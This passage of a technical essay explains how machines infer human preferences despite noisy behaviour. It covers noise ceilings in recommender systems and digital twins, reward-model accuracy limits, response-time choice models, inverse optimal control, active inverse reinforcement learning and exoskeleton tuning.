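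Designers could try to prevent this by making robots less confident than the evidence justifies. The robots would be more willing to wait, but they would also be less useful because they would make worse decisions. This loss of usefulness is larger when robots have more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should represent a robot's uncertainty as accurately as they can.

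### Timid and aggressive assistance

Many assistive robots can combine a person's input with their own plan instead of simply obeying or overruling the person. Someone might steer a robot arm with a joystick while the robot predicts which object they want and moves partly toward it. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) compared timid assistance, which mostly follows the person, with aggressive assistance, which gives more weight to the robot's prediction.

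According to *Assistive Teleoperation*, a summary of the results, whether people preferred aggressive or timid help from the robot depended on the situation. They preferred aggressive help when a task was very hard to do by direct control, and timid help when the robot predicted the wrong goal. On easy tasks opinions were divided, because some people liked the small gain in efficiency and others wanted to stay in control. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people like autonomous help.

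The robot can't be certain its prediction is right, so Dragan and Srinivasa propose that it help more when it is more confident. In a later paper, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they say the amount of help should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

This works well only if the robot's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right. Suppose the robot considers only a cup and a bowl as possible goals, but the person is reaching for a plate next to the bowl. If the person's movements fit the bowl 20 times better than the cup, and both seemed equally likely at first, the robot will assign the bowl a 95 percent probability. It will then help aggressively and pull the arm away from the plate. Its confidence reflects only how much better the bowl explains the movements than the cup does, and both may explain them poorly. A safer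 robot would also check how well each goal explains the movements, and return control to the person if none fits well.

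## How is the limit set by human inconsistency measured?

When no goal on a robot's list explains a person's movements well, the list may be missing the right goal, or the movements may be too noisy for any goal to explain. To tell these cases apart, designers need to know how well the best possible predictor would do. Researchers call that predictor's score the *noise ceiling*. If the score measures error, where lower is better, this limit is a floor.

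### Comparing people with themselves

The basic method is to have someone repeat the same trial and see how much their actions differ. Suppose a person sets the dial twice, with independent noise of variance σ² each time. Their ideal and any constant bias are the same both times, so they cancel out of the difference, which has variance 2σ². Half the average squared difference therefore estimates σ².

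A perfect predictor typically comes closer to someone's next action than their previous action does, because comparing two actions includes the noise twice. If a person's settings have a standard deviation of 2, two of them typically differ by 2.83, while a perfect predictor, which always guesses the person's average, typically misses by 2.

Asking people each question twice doesn't show exactly how accurately their choices could be predicted. In one of the gamble experiments, people reversed their choice 24 percent of the time. If every question were equally difficult, the best predictor would be right 86 percent of the time. But if people were fully consistent on about half the questions and chose at random on the rest, it would be right only 76 percent of the time. Researchers need to ask each question more than twice to distinguish these cases.

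When a predictor is scored by its correlation with people's answers, the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between their first and second answers. If the two sets of answers correlated at 0.64, a perfect predictor would correlate at 0.8 with either set. *The Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems*, by Bellogín, Said and de Vries, traces this rule in the recommender systems field to a 1995 movie-rating study by Hill and colleagues.

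### The magic barrier

A recommender system predicts how much someone will like a film or a product, often from their past ratings. In 2004, Herlocker and colleagues speculated that these systems were approaching a "magic barrier", where people's inconsistency would prevent further gains in accuracy. Said and Bellogín (2018), in *Coherence and Inconsistencies in Rating Behavior*, derive the barrier from a simple model of a user's rating of a film:

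rating = μ + ε

Here μ is the average rating this user would give this film over many repetitions, and ε is noise with variance σ². If the system predicts a rating *f*, its average squared error is

(f − μ)² + σ²

The system can reduce the first term to zero by predicting μ, but it can't change the second. Even a system that knew every user's average rating for every film would therefore have a typical error of

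barrier = √(average of σ² over all users and films)

This is the prediction error that remained on the dial after unlimited trials, extended to many people and items.

To estimate the barrier, Said and Bellogín use data from Moviepilot, a German film site where users rate films from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5. In spring 2011, 306 users gave 6,299 new ratings to films they had already rated. The users saw films drawn at random from their own lists and could skip any they didn't want to rate.

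*Critique on Natural Noise in Recommender Systems* (Al Jurdi, Bou Abdo and colleagues, 2021) gives an estimated barrier of 0.61 and a typical error of about 1.8 for Moviepilot's own system. The squares of the error from noise and the error from other sources add up to the total squared error. On these figures, the system was far from the barrier, because noise would explain only about 11 percent of its squared error.

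### Is 0.61 the right number?

The published procedure averages a user's ratings of a film, then averages the squared distances from that mean. With only two ratings, the calculated mean tends to be closer to them than the user's true mean is. If the ratings differ by *d*, each is d/2 from the calculated mean, so the procedure gives a variance of d²/4. If the true variance is σ², d² averages 2σ², so the estimate averages half the true variance. The estimated barrier is then too low by a factor of about √2.

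The usual correction is to divide the sum of squared distances by one less than the number of ratings. Bellogín and colleagues define the barrier differently again, as the typical difference between the two ratings, which makes it too high by √2. The choice of formula makes a large difference to what a reported barrier of 0.61 means:

| How the estimate treats two ratings | What it recovers | Noise implied by 0.61 |
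|---|---|---|
| Divides the squared distances by two | σ/√2 | 0.86 |
| Divides by one | σ | 0.61 |
| Uses the typical difference | σ√2 | 0.43 |

Al Jurdi and colleagues attribute the 0.61 to the procedure in the first row, so the corrected barrier would be about 0.86. Noise would then account for only about 23 percent of the system's squared error.

A change of taste between the two ratings has the opposite effect. The first rating came from the user's ordinary activity on the site, possibly long before the survey. If a user's true opinion typically changed by an amount D in the meantime, the procedure's variance would average

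σ²/2 + D²/4

The two errors would cancel if D were about 1.4 times σ. Users may also have remembered their first rating and repeated it, which would lower the estimate. Two ratings per film are not enough to separate these effects.

Most services have no repeated ratings, so Said and Bellogín looked for a substitute. They found that users whose ratings varied more within a genre tended to have higher barriers, with a correlation of about 0.40. But Bellogín and colleagues report that the spread of all a user's ratings, ignoring genre, correlated about as strongly (0.43). People who use more of the scale may have more room to be inconsistent. Spread is also a poor sign of noise in any one person, since someone can consistently love some horror films and hate others.

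### When two systems are too close to rank

Even a perfect system's measured error depends on which ratings people happen to give that day. Jasberg and Sizov (2017), in *The Magic Barrier Revisited*, therefore treat the barrier as a range of possible scores. If all N ratings have the same noise, the barrier's standard deviation is about

σ/√(2N)

Researchers asked 67 people to rate five film and television trailers on a five-star scale, five times each. Other trailers shown in between made earlier answers harder to remember. The researchers then scored three simulated recommenders on each round of ratings. The rounds produced three different rankings of the recommenders, and the one that predicted everyone's average rating did not always rank first.

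Jasberg and Sizov put the barrier at 0.73 stars, but this figure covers only the 213 combinations of person and trailer where the ratings varied. Including the other 122, where people gave the same rating all five times, would lower the barrier to about 0.58. The researchers also divide by five where the usual correction divides by four, and applying that correction as well would raise the barrier from 0.58 to about 0.65.

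In simulations, rankings were unreliable when the relative difference between two systems was less than 15 percent. A fixed difference was also harder to detect between good systems than between bad ones, because noise made up more of the good systems' error. A developer could therefore keep paying for improvements even when the measured gains could be due to luck.

This warning is too strong when both systems predict the same ratings. Much of the noise is then common to both scores, so a comparison of their errors on each rating can detect small differences even near the barrier. Suppose one system predicts everyone's average exactly and another misses each average by 0.2 stars. With 213 ratings and σ = 0.73, comparing scores from separate rounds would rank the worse system first about 29 percent of the time. Comparing the two errors on each rating would do so only about 2 percent of the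 time.

Jasberg and Sizov also applied their noise estimates to 2.8 million ratings from the Netflix Prize, a public contest to improve film recommendations. They got a barrier of about 0.67, compared with the winner's error of 0.86. The estimate is rough because it assumes that people rating films on Netflix are as inconsistent as people rating trailers in a paid survey. Greater accuracy may also have been of little use to Netflix. Al Jurdi and colleagues say the company did not adopt the winning algorithm, having realized that a lower error does not always mean better recommendations.

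### Simulated individuals

Researchers now use people's consistency to judge *digital twins*, language models meant to answer questions as a particular person would. Park, Zou and colleagues built simulations of 1,052 American adults from two-hour interviews and surveys for *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They tested the simulations on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, without giving them the person's own answers to those questions. The participants answered the questions again two weeks later and matched their first answers 79.5 percent of the time.

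Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, also tested how consistently people answer the same questions. Their 2,058 participants answered about 500 questions, then answered 88 of them again about two weeks after the third round. The repeated questions came mostly from experiments on biases in judgment and a survey about prices. Average agreement between the two sets of answers was 81.7 percent.

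A common summary divides a simulation's accuracy by the participants' agreement with themselves. The last column below instead shows how far each method got from a simple baseline toward that agreement:

| | Accuracy | Divided by self-agreement | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park: most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Park: demographic information only | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Park: interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
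| Park: model also trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Toubia: random guessing | 59.2% | 72% | 0% |
| Toubia: digital twins | 71.7% | 88% | 56% |

A simulation that gives every participant the most common answer scores 75 percent on this measure, although it uses no information about any individual. If people answered a yes-or-no question at random, a simulation that also answered at random would score 100 percent.

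The scoring rule makes some results look better too. Toubia and colleagues give partial credit on numerical scales. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a set of 19 further studies with the same participants, uses a similar rule. In its example, a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. Always answering 4 would score at least 0.5 for any person. The later studies therefore also report the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is higher only if the twins capture differences between people.

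Agreement with oneself is also the wrong ceiling, because it includes the noise in both answers. If people's two answers are independent and their opinions don't change, the true ceiling for Park and colleagues' questions is between 79.5 and 89 percent. The study's correlations allow a more exact estimate. For questions with ordered answers, the participants' two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.76, and the best prompted simulation had a correlation of 0.64 with the participants. Dividing 0.64 by 0.76 gives 84 percent, but dividing it by the true ceiling, √0.76 or 0.87, gives about 73 percent. Park and colleagues report a similar corrected figure, 0.74, after also allowing for inconsistency in the simulation itself.

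A single ratio can also hide systematic errors. About 45 percent of Toubia and colleagues' participants refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a smaller risk of death than the flu it prevented, but only 4 percent of their digital twins did. In Park and colleagues' economic games, played for real money, the simulations based on interviews and surveys predicted choices slightly less well than predicting the average choice for everyone. Participants' own earlier choices were much closer to their later ones, so noise was not the main obstacle.

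Some of the twins' errors probably come from human inconsistency. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) found that, on 68 of the repeated questions, twins tended to do worse where people repeated their own answers less consistently (a correlation of 0.62). The question format may explain part of this correlation, because a changed answer lowers the score more on a yes-or-no question than on a scale with partial credit. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) points out that none of these scores show how many human answers a researcher could do without.

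### Reward models and disagreement between raters

A *reward model* predicts which of two AI outputs people will prefer, so that developers don't need a person to judge every output. Its accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the highest accuracy that human inconsistency allows. *DualEval* (2026) reports that one reward model picked the output people preferred for 87.5 percent of math prompts but only 73.9 percent of coding prompts. The model may be better at judging math, or people may judge math more consistently. The test left out ties, which probably removed many of the pairs that people find hardest to judge.

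*IsoVRBench* (2026) tests reward models for video on pairs made with specific interventions, such as reusing frames, and compares them with people, who judged 45 pairs of each type. Human agreement ranged from 84 to 100 percent and was always above the best reward model's score, though in two cases the difference could be due to chance. Much of the reward models' error on these pairs was therefore avoidable. But when people compared videos from three similar generators, their average agreement was only 59.4 percent, so the ceiling for one set of pairs is little help in estimating the ceiling for another, even within the same study.

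Researchers can also set a ceiling too high by using the same votes to pick the winner and to measure agreement with it. *TASTE* (2026), a collection of designers' preferences about AI-generated graphics, has five people vote on each pair. It calculates the ceiling as the average share of votes on the winning side, which is 74.1 percent. If all five people voted by tossing coins, the formula would still give about 69 percent, although no model could predict the winner more than half the time.

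*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this problem by dividing the raters into two groups, estimating the ceiling from one and scoring the model against the other. If a model clearly beats the ceiling, the paper treats this as a warning of an error in the test, such as a ceiling estimate that is too low or test answers that leaked into training, rather than as evidence that the model is superhuman.

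A ceiling also depends on how many ratings the researchers average. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and individual ratings had a reliability of only 0.138. This implies a maximum correlation of 0.37 with one person's rating, but 0.74 with the average of about seven. Fifty ratings per image would raise the maximum to about 0.94 because more of the raters' differences would average out, even though the streets would be no easier to judge.

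Those differences may be genuine, however. *TripScore* (2025) found that people judging travel plans agreed on 71.7 percent of verdicts, with three verdicts to choose from. It assumes that each case has one correct verdict and that everyone errs at the same rate, which implies that each person is right 83.9 percent of the time. By the same reasoning, a model that agreed with people 60.3 percent of the time was right 68.9 percent of the time. But two travelers may want different holidays, in which case the formula removes as noise some of the differences that a personal assistant most needs to learn. Repeating questions to the same person, as in the earlier formula for two raters, would separate genuine differences from error.

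### Predicting actions and knowing the objective

A machine can learn what someone wants even when the noise ceiling is low. Suppose a person prefers A to B but chooses A only 60 percent of the time. No predictor can be right about more than 60 percent of these choices on average. Yet after 131 independent choices, there is a 99 percent probability that the option they picked more often is the one they prefer.

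*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about training AI models on people's comparisons. Noise in the comparisons changes the bound on performance when data is limited, but as data and optimization grow, the same bound applies with or without noise.

A machine can also reach the ceiling without learning the objective. On the misleading dial, it would do so by always predicting 53, which is not the person's ideal.

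### A design that separates noise, bias and drift

A better experiment would repeat the task several times within a session and over many sessions. In the dial task, the researchers would hide the numbers, start the dial at a random position and put other tasks between repetitions so that people couldn't copy their last setting.

The differences between settings then depend on how far apart in time they are. Suppose that fast noise has a variance of 3, each day's offset has a variance of 1, and the ideal moves by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.5 each day. Half the average squared difference between two settings would be:

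| Time between settings | Half the average squared difference |
|---|---|
| Same session | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 4.1 |
| 10 days | 5.3 |
| 20 days | 6.5 |

The first row gives the fast noise. The jump between the first two rows comes mostly from the daily offset, and the steady rise afterward comes from drift. An experiment with only two settings per person, a fixed time apart, would combine all three into one number.

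The table can't show bias, because a constant bias cancels out of every difference. Measuring bias requires each session to also include trials with a known goal, like the earlier task of reproducing a level the person has just felt. These trials also help identify what is drifting. The person's aim is probably changing if the settings drift in both tasks, while the ideal is probably changing if they drift only when the person chooses freely.

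Measuring this takes many repetitions. Even without drift, ten sessions of five settings would estimate the variance of the daily offset with a standard error of about 0.8, when the true value is 1. Combining 60 people would reduce the error to about 0.1, but the result would be an average for the group. In *Subjective Assessment Experiments That Recruit Few Observers With Repetitions (FOWR)*, Pérez, Janowski and colleagues (2021) instead propose having three or four people each rate the same material several times. This better measures how consistent those people are, but gives little information about how much preferences differ across a population.

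## What other information can lower the limit?

Repeating a task many times is slow. A record of someone's choices or final settings leaves out most of what they did, such as how long they hesitated and how they corrected their movements. A machine can use these details to learn more from each trial. It can also pick situations that reveal more, take physical measurements or ask questions.

### Fast choices and slow ones

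People usually choose quickly when one option seems much better and slowly when the options seem similarly good. *Time will tell* uses this pattern to solve a problem with learning from choices.

Suppose someone chooses A over B 60 percent of the time. It seems obvious that they prefer A, but this follows only with some assumption about the noise. Their impressions might fluctuate so that A seems better by 1 in 60 percent of trials and B seems better by 4 in the rest. On average, B would then be better by

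0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 1 = 1

although they choose it less often. Choices show which option was ahead each time, but not by how much, so no number of them could rule this out.

Response times can rule it out, because a lead of 4 should produce a faster choice than a lead of 1. If B had these large leads, the fastest choices would all be for B. The paper proves that the person must like A at least as much as B if

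(1 − p) × F_B(t) ≤ p × F_A(t) for every time t

Here *p* is the share of choices that go to A, and F_A(t) and F_B(t) are the shares of A choices and B choices made within time *t*. For any time limit *t*, the person must choose A within that limit at least as often as B.

This holds because each time limit corresponds to a minimum lead, so the condition means that, for any given amount, A leads by more than that amount at least as often as B does. Adding up the differences between those two frequencies over all possible amounts gives A's average lead, which therefore can't be negative. The exact relation between leads and seconds doesn't matter, as long as larger leads produce faster choices.

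With symmetric noise, response times can even rank two options that a person has never compared. Suppose they choose C over A 80 percent of the time, and C over B equally often. In each comparison, C's lead is below zero in 20 percent of trials, so by symmetry it is more than twice its average in another 20 percent. Those trials with the largest leads produce the fastest quarter of the C choices. If the slowest choice in that quarter takes two seconds against A but one second against B, C's average lead over A must be smaller than its average lead over B, so the person prefers A to B.

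These results still require the noise to average zero. If misleading packaging always made A look better than it is, the person would choose A often and quickly, and the condition would hold. Response times can replace an assumption about the shape of the noise, but they don't reveal a bias.

The time a person takes to choose can be informative about their preferences even without the choice itself. In *Measuring intertemporal preferences using response times*, Chabris, Laibson and colleagues (2008) estimated from response times alone how people weigh money now against money later.

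### Careful people and strong preferences

The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists often use to explain response times, can separate strong preferences from careful choosing, which choices alone can't do. It describes a person as gathering noisy evidence until one option is far enough ahead. If *v* is the difference in value and *b* is the amount of evidence the person requires, then

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−2bv))

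average decision time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh(bv) is the share of choices that go to A minus the share that go to B. The choices give only the product of *b* and *v*, but the average time supplies a second equation, so the machine can solve for both.

This helps with the two people who share a thermostat, one of whom chooses the warmer setting 80 percent of the time and the other the cooler one 95 percent of the time. Suppose the person who likes warmth takes one second to decide on average. If the other person also averages one second, their preference is about 1.8 times as strong. If they average 3.2 seconds, the two preferences are equally strong and the person who likes the cold is just more careful.

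However, the model assumes that everyone's evidence is equally noisy. If one person had twice another's noise, difference in value and threshold, both would make the same choices in the same time. A machine that compares people must therefore assume something about their noise.

Timing is most useful when preferences are strong. The most reliable person on the dial, who says "too high" practically every time, should say it faster when the level is further above their ideal. Formulas from Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, imply the following amounts of Fisher information about *v* in a single answer, if the machine knows that *b* is 1:

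| Difference in value | Picks the better option | Choice alone | Choice and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 | 0.33 |

In the last row, one timed choice is worth about 34 untimed ones. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) gives the example of an online shop where people skip nearly every product, but a quick skip suggests a stronger dislike than a slow one. The paper fitted the diffusion model to participants in three real datasets, then simulated their choices. A system that used response times was better at finding each simulated person's favorite option in a limited time. Timing added little when preferences were weak.

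### Do real response times help?

Most of the evidence for these savings comes from simulated response times. For example, Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on preferences between AI-generated images, but a computer model produced both the choices and the response times.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tested real response times in *ResponseRank*. Their method sorts a rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model to predict larger differences in value for the faster ones. It doesn't compare times between raters, so it doesn't matter if some people are slower in general. With simulated times, the method needed 61 to 83 percent as much data as training on choices alone.

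It performed poorly with real times. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared AI-written answers. The workers also had to rate the strength of their preferences and justify them, which may have hidden any link between time and preference. Even without those extra tasks, the time someone takes to judge two long answers depends partly on reading time.

Agreement between raters was a better guide to the strength of a preference. Using it to rank the comparisons raised the reward model's score on a separate test by 3 percentage points. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair, while recording the time takes almost no extra work.

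Timing did help in a simpler task with real people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to estimate a group's average preference when each person may answer only once. Suppose three-quarters of people prefer A by 0.5 and the rest prefer B by 2, so B is better by 0.125 on average. If everyone follows the diffusion model with a threshold of 1, about 55 percent of choices still go to A, and a model trained on choices alone will favor A no matter how many people answer.

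Their method weights each choice by its response time so that the weighted choices average out to the group's mean preference. It also estimates the threshold from response times, relying mostly on the fastest ones. They tested it on data from 98 people who had chosen between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. The weights people place on money and delay can be treated together as the direction of an arrow. With 5,000 anonymous choices, the estimated direction was about 3.6 degrees from the target, which was an average of estimates from each participant's own choices. Without response times, the error leveled off at between 6 and 7 degrees. The method therefore recovered from anonymous answers roughly what the researchers could have learned by tracking individuals.

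The theory assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A cautious person takes longer to decide no matter how much they care, so the method would tend to underestimate the strength of their preferences.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) also concludes that a model that must adapt to an unfamiliar kind of person can't always identify what that person values from their choices alone, but can if it has their response times too.

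### What people correct shows what they care about

People who pressed on two sensors corrected errors in the total force and mostly ignored errors that left the total unchanged. A machine can use such corrections to infer what a person is trying to do, because the errors someone corrects most firmly are probably the ones that matter to them.

Suppose someone slides a cup across a table, and small disturbances push it sideways and forward. If a disturbance has size *d* and the person makes a correction *u*, let the cost be

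q(d − u)² + ru²

where *q* is how much they mind the remaining error and *r* is how much they mind the effort. The best correction is

u = d × q/(q + r)

If the person corrects 90 percent of each sideways disturbance but 50 percent of each forward one, q/r is 9 for sideways errors and 1 for forward errors. The person minds sideways errors nine times as much as forward ones, perhaps because there is a vase beside the path. A machine that only averaged the cup's path would miss this, because the disturbances average zero in both directions.

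The calculation changes if stronger corrections are noisier, as they are with human muscles. Suppose each correction adds noise with a standard deviation of 25 percent of its size. This makes firm corrections riskier, so the same person corrects only 85 percent of a sideways disturbance. A machine that ignored this noise would infer that q/r was 5.8 instead of 9. It would attribute some of the person's caution to a dislike of effort, and more observations would make its estimate more precise but no more accurate.

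Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, include this signal-dependent noise when they work backward from movements to costs. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose a possible set of costs, and calculate how someone with those costs should move, given the noise in their senses and muscles.
2. At each moment of a real movement, estimate where the person thinks their hand is, which the machine can't observe.
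3. Use that estimate to predict the next position, and calculate how probable the actual position was.
4. Try other costs until the whole movement is as probable as possible.

The researchers simulated arm movements with three known costs, for effort and for still moving or accelerating at the end. Their method inferred these costs with a typical error of 0.027 on a logarithmic scale. When they left signal-dependent noise out of the method, the error rose to 1.766. Giving this simpler method a constant amount of noise, equal to the true average, reduced the error only to 0.702. Accuracy therefore depended on how the noise changed with the strength of the movement, as well as on how much noise there was.

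They also applied the method to a monkey's reaches, and reaches simulated with the inferred costs looked like the real ones. But nobody knows the monkey's true costs, so this is a weaker test. The researchers specified the noise in advance. A machine assisting someone with a tremor would need a noise model that fit that person, or it could mistake the tremor for indifference to accuracy.

### Choosing more revealing situations

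Some tasks can't separate the causes of a person's behavior, however well the machine models their noise. In *Inferring perceptual decision making parameters from behavior in production and reproduction tasks*, Neupärtl and Rothkopf (2021) recommend simulating a task before recruiting anyone. They consider tasks such as sliding a puck toward a target, where large overshoots are more likely than equally large undershoots. People with more variable movements should aim shorter to avoid large overshoots, while people who are less sure where the target is may do best to aim further. These effects can cancel, so a person with a lot of both kinds of noise could still aim at exactly the right distance. A simulation can show which targets would make it possible to distinguish the two effects.

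The same approach can reveal parts of an objective. Suppose someone can reach their garden only by crossing a muddy yard. If they value the garden at 5 and crossing the mud at −3, they behave exactly like someone who values the garden at 2 and doesn't mind mud. Opening a gate to a dry but slightly longer path would let an observer tell the two people apart, because only the one who minds mud would have a reason to use it.

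In *active inverse reinforcement learning*, the machine chooses which situations to observe. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it a fixed set of environments. The machine first cycles through them to get a rough estimate of the objective. It then calculates in which environment another demonstration would most reduce the remaining uncertainty, and observes the person there.

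In one test, a simulated person walked through 100 mazes with three goals of unknown value. A machine that chose the mazes from the start did as well after 20 demonstrations as one that cycled through them did after 100. Cycling through the mazes first delayed this advantage, although the researchers' mathematical guarantee relies on that initial cycling. Some of the mazes the machine chose most often had no route to any goal. The person wandered at random in them, which showed that the ordinary squares were all worth the same.

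Choosing where to watch makes no difference when every environment reveals the same information. Villin and colleagues also prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows, and the other is a bias that remains unless different environments expose the parts of the objective that the available ones don't. In a test on 1,000 new environments, the machine that chose where to watch had a worst-case loss about a third lower than the one that cycled through the environments, and about half that of one that watched in a single environment.

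All the demonstrators were simulated, and the machine had the correct noise level for them. A wrong noise level would add to the error. Real people might also need time to adjust to each new environment, and their behavior while they learned could be misleading.

### Measuring the body and asking questions

When laboratories tune an exoskeleton by the wearer's energy use, measurement noise matters most near the best setting, where energy use hardly changes. Suppose energy use rises by 1 percent when a setting is 5 units from the best one, and by 4 percent when it is 10 units away. A measurement error of 2 percent could then hide any difference within about 7 units of the best setting. This may be partly why shifting people's preferred hip timings made no significant difference to their measured energy use.

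The wearer can instead say which settings feel better. These judgments are noisy too, as the ankle exoskeleton study showed, but they reflect comfort, stability and anything else the wearer notices.

Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, point out that preferences alone don't explain why someone likes a setting. If the device changes, the wearer has to start again. Their method therefore learns simultaneously how the settings affect the wearer's body and how much the wearer values those effects.

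In each trial, the wearer tries a new setting, the machine measures outcomes such as energy use, and the wearer says whether they prefer the new setting to the previous one. The machine then updates both models and picks the next setting based on how much it should reveal about the wearer's preferences, either directly or by improving predictions of how their body will respond. After the last trial, it chooses the setting with the best predicted outcomes. If the wearer later got a different exoskeleton, the machine would have to relearn how the settings affected them, but it could reuse its model of their priorities.

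So far, Park and Collins have tested the method only on simulated users, 30 in the main setup. It worked across a range of noise levels and needed fewer trials than a standard way of choosing questions. The simulated users also adapted to the device, reaching 95 percent of full adaptation after 200 comparisons. At two minutes each, those comparisons would take 6 hours and 40 minutes. The method also depends on measuring the right outcomes. If a wearer cared mainly about motor noise and the machine measured only effort and speed, the method would miss their main priority.

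### Which of these count as learning from behavior alone?

Response times and the details of a movement count as behavior because they are part of the action itself. A machine that chooses the situation is no longer a passive observer, but it still observes only behavior. The University of Washington group's algorithm is similar, since it learns by changing how the machine responds.

Energy measurements do not count as observed behavior, because they measure part of the cost directly. Comparisons are harder to classify. Trying a new setting and switching back is behavior, but telling a researcher which setting felt better is reporting a preference. Park and Collins use both energy measurements and reported preferences, so their method does not learn from behavior alone.

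The distinction matters most for bias. On the misleading dial, the person might turn to 53 without hesitation and firmly correct any drift from it, so neither their speed nor their corrections would show that their ideal was 50. With an accurate dial, they would settle at 50 instead. This would show that the two dials differed, but the machine would need other evidence to determine which was accurate.
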